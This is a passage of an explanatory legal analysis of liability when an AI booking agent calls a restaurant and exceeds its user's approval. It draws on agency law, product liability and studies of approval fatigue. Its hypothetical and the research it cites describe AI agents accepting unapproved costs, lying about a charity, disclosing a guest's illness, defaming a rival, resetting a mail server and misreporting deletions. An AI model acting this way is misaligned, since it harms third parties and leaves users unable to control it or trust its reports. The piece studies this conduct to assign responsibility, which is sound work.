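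Llewellyn's blanket assent is the closest comparison. The user settled the purpose, the number of guests and the date, and must have realised that a restaurant would have some conditions. By saying yes without asking about them, the user accepted the conditions a diner would expect. The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour the user. Llewellyn's customer could have read the form before signing it, but the host had not yet stated its terms when the user said yes.

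Llewellyn's customer also dealt directly with the business, whereas the user's assent has to reach the restaurant through the AI agent. A case about roof shingles shows how assent can pass through a human agent. In *Dye v. Tamko*, summarised in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), homeowners hired roofers, who ordered, unwrapped and installed the shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the packaging. The court held the homeowners to those terms, including a clause requiring arbitration, although they had never seen the packages. Asking the roofers to buy shingles was enough to authorise them to accept the terms of sale.

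The result is harsh on homeowners who never saw a wrapper, and it shows that an approval can reach quite far. The homeowners were bound by their arbitration clause and Paul wasn't bound by his, because theirs concerned disputes over the shingles being purchased, while his concerned childhood bullying, which had nothing to do with buying books.

### The restaurant call under these rules

"Arrange" could mean only finding out what was on offer, in which case the AI agent had no actual authority to accept either the deposit or the minimum spend. But the question gave a definite date and number of guests, and an assistant who heard "yes" would probably book the table. A user who only wanted a quote would be expected to say so. The ambiguous word came from the AI agent, which counts slightly in the user's favour. Kolt notes that under agency law, a legal agent who is unsure what the principal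 wants can have a duty to ask.

The deposit is the easier of the two terms. Restaurants commonly ask large parties for one because 20 empty seats are hard to fill at short notice. The €500 here comes to €25 a guest. If this restaurant won't hold the table without a deposit, paying it is close to "necessary" for the dinner, in the language of section 2.02. The restaurant might have to show that places of its kind usually keep the money when a party cancels. If it can, the deposit probably falls within the AI agent's implied authority.

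The minimum spend is a harder case. At €2,000, it is 67% more than the €1,200 the user expected, or €100 a head instead of €60. Suppose first that the user had mentioned €60 a head earlier in the same conversation. A human assistant who heard that would know what the user meant by "dinner" and would exceed their authority by accepting €100 a head. The AI agent had the same information, so a court following the analogy should reach the same result.

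If the user never mentioned a price, the percentage doesn't settle much, since the assistant had no figure to compare with €2,000. Desai and Riedl's assistant paid twice what the postal service would have charged, and probably had authority to do so. The kind of restaurant matters more. A minimum of €100 a head is unremarkable where most people spend €90, but it would make any sensible assistant stop if the restaurant were a pizzeria.

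It also matters whether the assistant could have checked. The document had to leave that afternoon and the boss was on the phone, but an assistant booking a dinner can usually tell the host that they'll ring back in ten minutes. When asking is that easy, it is less reasonable to commit €800 of somebody else's money on a guess. The minimum spend is therefore a close case, and a user with no record of having mentioned a budget could well lose.

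A user who wins on this point doesn't get the table for 20 without the minimum. The restaurant offered the date and its conditions together, so if the AI agent had no power to accept them, there is no booking. A user who learns of the terms and goes ahead with the dinner may have accepted the whole deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

The false claim about the charity, the guest's illness and the poisoning story clearly fall outside the AI agent's actual authority, because no reasonable assistant would think that arranging dinner involved any of them. That doesn't decide who must compensate the people hurt, because someone can owe damages for an act they never authorised.

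All this concerns actual authority, and the restaurant can also rely on apparent authority if the user gave it reason to. The AI agent presumably told the host whose name to put the booking under, but under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, an agent's statement about itself isn't enough on its own. A call from the user's own phone number is slightly better evidence, because the user supplied the number. Like Arillotta's email address, though, it connects the caller with the user without showing what the caller may agree to.

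The restaurant has two better arguments. The first is that the user told the AI agent to call and arrange a dinner in the user's name, so when the agent said it was doing that, it was passing on the user's own message. The host could then assume that the caller had the usual powers of someone booking a table, as the singers did with Edison's booking agent. The second is that, if the user has sent the same AI agent before and paid the bill without complaint, the restaurant can point to the user's own conduct. Either argument would cover the deposit, and probably a minimum of €2,000 at a restaurant where that is ordinary, but not €20,000 or a year of Saturdays, because no host could reasonably think that someone booking one dinner had agreed to that.

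Heyneman's sponsorship looks different from the restaurant booking under these rules. His AI agent agreed to spend 24,000 francs against his instructions, so it had no actual authority. To hold him to the deal, the organisers would have needed something Heyneman himself had said or done to suggest that the agent could spend that much.

### Limits that the restaurant cannot see

A supporter of the strict view will object again that the host can't see the user's private limits. Desai and Riedl take this worry seriously in their account of human agency. They write that if the law always favoured principals, third parties could never rely on a legal agent.

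Apparent authority exists to prevent that. Edison's company lost because the singers had no way of knowing about its private limit. Under a similar rule in Section 2.06, a principal whose existence the counterparty doesn't know of can't rely on secret instructions that cut the legal agent's power below what a third party would have expected. A court might well borrow that rule if the host thought she was speaking to the customer in person, since a private budget is that kind of instruction.

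The reply is less complete for AI agents than for people, because the belief must trace back to the principal. Customers can draw conclusions from the titles, offices and counters that a company gives its employees. Businesses that put chatbots on their websites do something comparable. Hinojosa therefore argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that a business should honour what its chatbot promises, since customers meet it under the company's brand, in an official role, and can't check its limits. A private user who has an AI agent telephone a restaurant gives the host no such signs, so everything the host knows comes from the agent itself.

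A restaurant that can't show apparent authority may still have a claim under section 2.05, on estoppel. This section protects someone who justifiably changes position to their own loss because they believe a deal is on another person's account. The other person is liable if they caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A host who turned away another party for 14 March has changed position, and a user who let an AI agent make bookings with no price limit was arguably careless. A host with plenty of empty tables would have no such claim. The previous Restatement also had a catch-all, "inherent agency power", for some cases with neither actual nor apparent authority, but the third Restatement dropped it.

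Better technology may let the other party see the limits of the user's approval. Desai and Riedl point out that when an AI agent buys online, it usually has to go through the seller's own software, and the two sides can build in checks on who the buyer is and what the agent may do. A phone call has no such software layer. Blycha, Myint and colleagues explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that even online, current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act but not "under what legal authority the AI agent acted". A signed mandate, which is a cryptographic record of what the user approved, might supply some of this missing information if the restaurant could read it before accepting the booking.

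The biggest difference between an AI agent and a human assistant is who pays when they exceed their authority. An assistant who spends $150 against a limit of $100 has to find the other $50. A counterparty misled by a human about their authority can generally claim from that human, so a rule that releases the principal still leaves somebody to pay. When an AI agent calls a restaurant and exceeds its authority, the same rule releases the user and leaves the restaurant with a claim against software that owns nothing. If the restaurant isn't to bear the loss itself, the obvious candidate is the company that built the agent.

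## The view that the company behind the agent should answer

The third view of the restaurant call is that the provider should bear most of the loss from what the AI agent improvised, because the provider made nearly all the decisions that led to it.

The provider chose the model, which largely determines how often the AI agent makes things up. The provider also wrote the question that the user answered, and had the agent ask permission once, before dialling, and not again when the host named a price.

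Providers can also learn from mistakes in a way that users can't. A user whose AI agent accepts an expensive minimum spend at a restaurant learns about one bad booking, but a provider with records of 100,000 calls can see which terms its agent accepts too readily and correct the problem for everyone at once.

In law and economics, the lowest-cost avoider is the party who could have prevented a loss most cheaply. Making that party pay for the loss gives it a reason to prevent the loss whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this idea, taken from a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed, to AI agents. They point out that users may find it hard to judge whether an agent has a defect. Even a user who finds one may have no way to change how the agent works.

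### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. Suppose an AI agent makes 100,000 group bookings a year, and everyone's time is worth €20 an hour. In 1% of the bookings, the agent accepts terms that cost the user €800 more than they meant to spend, as the minimum spend does in the restaurant call. The losses come to €800,000 a year, or €8 a booking.

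| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Spends five minutes working out what could go wrong and adds instructions | €167,000 | €400,000 | €233,000 |
| Restaurant | Spends six minutes ringing the user to confirm | €200,000 | €720,000 | €520,000 |
| Provider | Makes the AI agent ask for a price limit and check before exceeding it | €117,000 | €720,000 | €603,000 |

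The provider's figure includes €100,000 for building and maintaining the check and about €17,000 for the 30 seconds each user spends answering. Typing "nothing over €1,500" without being asked would take no longer, but the user first has to realise that a restaurant might set a minimum. Many won't, and the AI agent may ignore the limit set by those who do, so the table is based on the assumption that users acting alone prevent only half the losses.

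The provider does best on these numbers, but most of its cost is fixed, so the restaurants' phone calls would be better value below about 55,000 bookings a year. A small start-up might therefore not be the lowest-cost avoider of an unwanted minimum spend, while a company like Google probably would be.

Size matters less for the poisoning story. Suppose the AI agent makes 100,000 calls a year and defames another business in one of every 10,000, doing €20,000 of damage each time. The ten incidents would do €200,000 of damage a year. Users could catch them only by listening in. Ten minutes on each call would cost about €333,000, which is more than the harm, and the host would already have heard the remark. The rival restaurant can't step in because it doesn't know the call is taking place. If the provider can stop eight of the ten incidents by spending €60,000 on testing and screening, it is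 by far the best placed to prevent the harm.

The same applies to the false claim about the charity. The case of the guest's illness is less clear, because the AI agent must have learned of it somewhere. If the user pasted in a message that mentioned it, they could easily have left that message out.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The worry that people will blame the wrong party predates AI agents. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human becomes a "moral crumple zone" and protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

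One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the designers had provided no gauge and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

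Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, which disabled the autopilot, and the pilots lost control within minutes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

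The approval prompt is the user's equivalent of the control room display, and on the restaurant call it showed no price. But Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability. She does think public perceptions can influence the law, and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their rights. A user who thinks "well, I did say yes" may pay the €2,000 and never complain to the provider.

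One of her examples suggests that the user might escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer, partly because the technician couldn't have known. A user who isn't on the phone call knows just as little about what the AI agent is saying. The user is easier to blame, though, because the "yes" looks like a decision.

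*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) explains how requiring human approval can make this worse. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and concluded that people generally can't do the checking such policies expect. The policies still reassure the public, so governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have rejected, and the operators take the blame when something goes wrong.

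Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to deploy the system.

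Something similar may be starting with AI agents. The law firm FKKS expects vendors to protect themselves by making "human-in-the-loop" oversight a condition of their contracts. On Green's reasoning, such a clause could shift the blame without preventing any mistakes. Asking "Go ahead?" before the restaurant call makes the provider look careful, but the AI agent is just as likely to accept the minimum spend.

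The comparison is imperfect because Green's operators were mostly public employees using tools their superiors had picked, whereas the user chose the AI agent and benefits from it. That makes it fairer to ask the user to bear some of the loss, but it doesn't make the prompt any better at preventing losses.

### Why the software cannot answer for itself

Agency law relies on human agents having something to lose. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that these agents behave well partly because their income, reputation and freedom depend on it. An AI agent has none of these, so the threat of liability can't make it more careful and can only affect the people and companies around it.

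The paper finds that AI agents can't reliably fulfil any of four duties that a legal agent owes a principal (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience). One AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted some names that it still had in the current session. So a user may not be able to trust the agent's own report of a phone call. Other studies in the paper found that AI agents missed limits their users had set, so even "nothing over €1,500" might not have prevented the €2,000 minimum. Cheong and colleagues warn that these findings may look different within a year.

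They also say that anyone who wants to sue would find it hard to prove whose decision caused a remark like the poisoning story, because several companies shape what an AI agent does.

Some scholars would treat the provider like an employer, who is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues think this fits AI agents badly, because courts decide whether an employee was acting in the course of work by looking at factors such as personal motives, which software doesn't have. But they endorse the principle behind the rule, that "liability should sit with whoever is best positioned to manage the risk".

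### Legal routes to the provider

To win a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the provider owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. FKKS thinks negligence may become the main way to hold providers liable, because a court can consider anything from testing before launch to the response after an incident. But there is no settled standard for how careful an AI agent must be, and benchmarks rank models but don't define competent conduct. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is the only kind of harm the minimum spend causes.

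The provider may reply that the user was careless too. Gabison and Xian accept that a user who fails to supervise an AI agent can be liable to people the agent harms. They add that how much supervision is needed depends on the risk, and that booking a holiday needs less than designing a library and ordering the materials. Booking a restaurant presumably needs even less.

Under **product liability** law, a claimant often doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the harm. For a faulty design, American courts commonly ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer alternative at a reasonable cost. FKKS suggests that an AI agent might be defective because it didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Someone suing over the restaurant call could point to Google's Gemini as a safer alternative, since Google says it ends the call if the restaurant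 asks for something outside the approved plan. The provider could answer that its AI agent is a service, not a product. American courts decide that case by case, and if the agent is a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence.

European law has removed that uncertainty. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name. An injured person can therefore claim from the brand they know without first working out which supplier made the mistake. A contract cannot exclude this liability, but a court can reduce it if the injured person was careless. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament.

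But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such injury or damage, doesn't trigger liability by itself, and neither does a breach of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that under the directive, the company selling an AI agent is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

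Hardly any of the harm from the restaurant call qualifies for compensation under the directive. The minimum spend, the deposit and the rival restaurant's lost business are all pure economic loss, and companies can't claim under it anyway. The sick guest could claim only if the disclosure caused a recognised psychological injury, and would also have to prove that the software was defective. National law may give any of these parties another remedy.

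A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) discusses the consequences with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided over bringing the rules back in October. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability already covers exploding chargers, but an unexpected restaurant bill is a harder case.

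**Consumer protection.** Many countries forbid businesses to mislead their customers. A provider that advertised an AI agent as never spending money without permission would face legal trouble over the €500 deposit. Cheong and colleagues want companies to state plainly that the software owes users no loyalty, since the word "agent" can suggest that it does. Consumer protection depends on what the provider said about its product. It also does little for the guest and the rival, who bought nothing from the provider.

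A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, though the software itself can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, the claimants allege that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against them. The court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, FKKS explains. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The allegations include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday has also argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply, which the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).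 The June ruling didn't decide whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

If a court treated the provider of a booking agent as the user's legal agent, the restaurant could sue a solvent company when the AI agent exceeded its authority. The rival might be able to sue it too, because legal agents are personally liable for their own wrongs. But a legal agent must agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and a provider will say that it agreed only to supply software. Because *Mobley* is about discrimination, a court also might not extend its reasoning to a dinner booking.

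**Duties of loyalty.** In 2015 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that technology companies holding personal data should owe their users duties like those of a financial adviser. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed this into a general duty of loyalty for digital platforms. Lina Khan and David Pozen were sceptical. Cheong and colleagues, who describe the debate, agree that such duties fit platforms awkwardly, because platforms serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely carry out tasks for them. The idea is more plausible for AI agents, which do carry out tasks for their users.

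A duty of loyalty would help if the provider took a commission for steering parties to expensive restaurants. This is plausible, since most of the 23 language models in a study the paper cites recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. But an AI agent that misjudges the user's budget hasn't been disloyal. The lie about the charity might even be loyal, if its purpose was to get the user a discount.

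### Objections to making the provider pay

A provider that has to pay for losses will raise its prices. In the example above, a provider that installed the price check and covered the remaining 10% of losses would spend €180,000 a year, or €1.80 a booking. Careful users would pay this along with careless ones, which is a little unfair. But without the check, users lose an average of €8 a booking, all of which falls on the 1% who lose €800 each. Most people would probably prefer to pay the €1.80. A free service would have to start charging, find the money elsewhere or stop making calls.

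Users who never bear a loss also have less reason to be careful. Some might let the AI agent book an expensive restaurant, enjoy the dinner and bill the provider for the difference. A sensible rule would at least make users pay for what they ate and drank, and reduce their claim if they were careless.

Courts already expect users to check an AI system's work when they can. Gabison and Xian discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers filed documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyers and their firm in 2023, and OpenAI bore no responsibility. But unlike the restaurant user, the lawyers had a finished text in front of them and a professional duty to check it.

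A provider can also object that it doesn't know what each user wants. Gabison and Xian note that providers can't anticipate every use of their AI agents and may not want to take on risks they can't measure. They suggest that courts and legislators first clarify who is liable. Providers and users can then divide the risk by contract. That works better for two businesses than for a private user, who usually has to accept the provider's terms.

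The objection is strong for the minimum spend, because the provider couldn't have known that the user was thinking of €60 a head. It fails for the poisoning story, since no user wants a booking agent to invent a crime. But even for the minimum spend, the provider could have asked about the budget. Once the prompt includes "What is the most you want to spend?", the user can prevent the loss in a few seconds, more easily than anyone else. A user who leaves the answer blank should then bear the extra €800, and the provider should bear it if the AI agent ignores the limit. This division is fair only if users read the question before they say yes.

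## Whether a quick yes shows that the user reviewed anything

Users can answer an AI agent's question in less than a second, often while doing something else. On the strict view, a quick "yes" is still a decision, and the user must accept its consequences. On the moderate view, it is evidence of what the user wanted. Both views are harder to defend if the user approved without any real review.

A review can fail because the user doesn't read what is on the screen. If the user wanted the dinner on 13 March and the AI agent asked about 14 March, they would have caught the mistake by reading the question carefully. A review can also fail because the agent hasn't yet written what it will say. Even a careful reading of "Go ahead?" would not have told the user about the €2,000 minimum spend or the poisoning story.

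Researchers have mostly studied unread text, because they can plant an error on a screen and count how many people miss it. It is much harder to plant an error that an AI agent will make ten minutes into a later conversation. The experiments are therefore good evidence about mistakes already on the screen, like the wrong date, but weaker evidence about what the agent says later, like the minimum spend.

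### How often users say yes

The best figures come from programming, where AI agents may ask for permission many times a day. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

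Many users turn off some or all of their agent's requests for approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that can do the most damage.

Experienced users approve fewer steps by hand. In a February 2026 Anthropic study of how much independence people give its agents, summarised on the website jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in. Some may just have got round to changing a default they never liked,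 according to the study's text, which The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

A programmer can watch the agent work and stop it, but the restaurant user isn't on the call and can't interrupt when the host names a price, so the yes before the call matters more.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. A provider therefore couldn't treat 200 earlier approvals as proof that a user trusted its agent or was happy with it, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

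### What a yes is worth as evidence

A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. For example, two hypothetical users might each receive 1,000 requests from an AI agent and approve about 97% of them.

| | Hasty user | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable requests | 950 | 980 |
| Unacceptable requests | 50 | 20 |
| Share of acceptable requests approved | 97% | 99% |
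| Share of unacceptable requests approved | 90% | 10% |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| A yes multiplies the odds that the action was acceptable by | 1.08 | 9.9 |

The number in the last row is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of acceptable requests that the user approves divided by the share of unacceptable ones. For the hasty user, that is 97 ÷ 90, or 1.08. Before this user answers, the odds that a request is acceptable are 950 to 50, or 19 to 1. A yes raises them to about 20.5 to 1, which moves the chance that the request is acceptable from 95.0% to 95.3%, so an observer learns almost nothing from it.

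The careful user's yes raises the odds from 49 to 1 (98%) to about 485 to 1 (99.8%). But judged only by their overall approval rate, the two users would seem equally attentive. To tell them apart, a researcher has to slip in some requests that people ought to refuse.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%.

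The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If they also approved 97% of the safe ones, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users approve all prompts, a yes from them would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1.12. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were working in a practice environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm.

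People did better in an experiment closer to everyday life. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them unrequested. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

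The unrequested action they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, so they were clearly reading something before they approved it. Allowing a call that might be useful isn't necessarily careless, but nobody in the experiment could see what the agent would say to the airport. For the restaurant call, the result therefore shows only that people readily agree to a call, not which words they would accept.

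### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s while studying computer aids in aircraft cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

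AI agents may make this worse. *Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests that fluent, confident behaviour makes an agent more persuasive even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users are also busy with their own goals while they supervise the agent. After many prompts, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people check an agent's work when they have time and all the information they need. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In some tasks the code contained a mistake that the automatic tests didn't catch, and the participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated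 their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 attempts when the tests had openly failed in the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that one bad booking wouldn't keep a user alert for long.

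Habituation is a different process, in which people stop noticing something because they have seen it often. It doesn't depend on trusting a machine's advice, and it happens even with warnings that tell people to stop. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. The participants heeded the permission warnings less and less, but their attention declined more slowly if the warnings kept changing appearance.

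Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent box to about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more the box looked like a software licence, the more readily people accepted it. Someone who books a large dinner once a year can hardly get used to that question, but they may still approve the restaurant call out of habit if the same AI agent has asked 50 other things that day in the same box with the same button.

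These findings apply directly to a date the user approved without reading. They matter less for the minimum spend, which even an alert user would have missed. Automation bias may still contribute there, because a user who trusts the agent to handle the call is less likely to add "nothing over €1,500" before it starts.

### Terms that nobody reads

People routinely agree to contracts they haven't read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another let the network share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 98% of the students missed these clauses, and nearly all agreed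 to join.

Real shoppers are no more diligent than the students, who knew they weren't buying anything. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left it too quickly to have read much.

Nobody would conclude that the students had agreed to give up their children. They assumed that the terms were the usual ones, which is roughly what Llewellyn meant by blanket assent. The restaurant user makes a similar assumption about the phone call. But a suspicious student could have scrolled down and found the clause, so it is less fair to criticise the restaurant user than the students for not knowing.

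### When the important fact is not on the screen

Some prompts leave out what the user needs to know even though the information exists. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and their users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the file to run. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

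Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the missing information matters. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a person who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instructions.

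Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmless and half violations like this one. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmless requests approved | Violations approved | A yes multiplies the odds by | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
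| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Between the first prompt and the third, the share of violations that people approved fell by 22.5 percentage points. Rearranging the same facts lowered the share by another 8.3 points, but after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

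This experiment is the closest match to the restaurant call, because people who saw only the short description often couldn't see anything wrong. It suggests that many bad approvals come from the prompt rather than the person reading it, which supports the argument that the provider should be responsible. But the missing facts in the experiment already existed, so a better prompt could include them. Before a phone call, a prompt can only ask about what is likely to come up, such as the price.

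### Better prompts and their cost

If people tire of answering prompts, one remedy is to ask them less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent makes sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. It is less clear that people review the remaining prompts more carefully. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything case by case. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The rules also did not reliably save time once the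 time spent writing them was included.

Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would still let most of them through. Fewer prompts seem to help mainly when something else checks the commands. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, but in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as covering the action. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't clearly include permission to overwrite the project's history.

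**Specific wording.** In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt more than halved the share of violations that people approved. But people took about 17 seconds longer over each decision than with the short description, found the work more tiring and approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The extra time matters little to someone booking one dinner, but it adds up to about 28 minutes a day for a programmer who answers 100 prompts.

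Browser warnings also suggest that wording and layout matter. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of the warnings about insecure connections in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The browsers differed in their users as well as their warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap.

Clearer information can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues report that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

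People seem to engage more when the question is worth thinking about. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. They may reject some plans just to ask for changes, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Still, a booking agent that presented a short plan, with a price limit and the terms it would accept, would probably get a more considered answer than one that asked "Go ahead?"

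Making people wait can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about food with advice from an AI system. Some had to wait before they saw the advice, others had to decide first, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow bad advice than explaining the advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a provider that wants to keep its customers has a reason not to use them.

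**Approving the result.** A user who approves a finished text at least has something to check, but participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden mistakes in finished code. Those who found one spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants raised their success rate from 28% to 51%, though their confidence barely changed. Reviewing results works better than a bare yes, but it takes time, and people may also need to learn how their last review turned out.

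On a phone call, the nearest equivalent is to ask the host to wait while the user checks the terms. That check would catch the €2,000 minimum but not the poisoning story.

Nearly all of these tests took place in artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people supervise AI agents in their real work. Someone spending €2,000 of their own money may well check more carefully than a volunteer with nothing at stake.

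### How courts treat an unread signature

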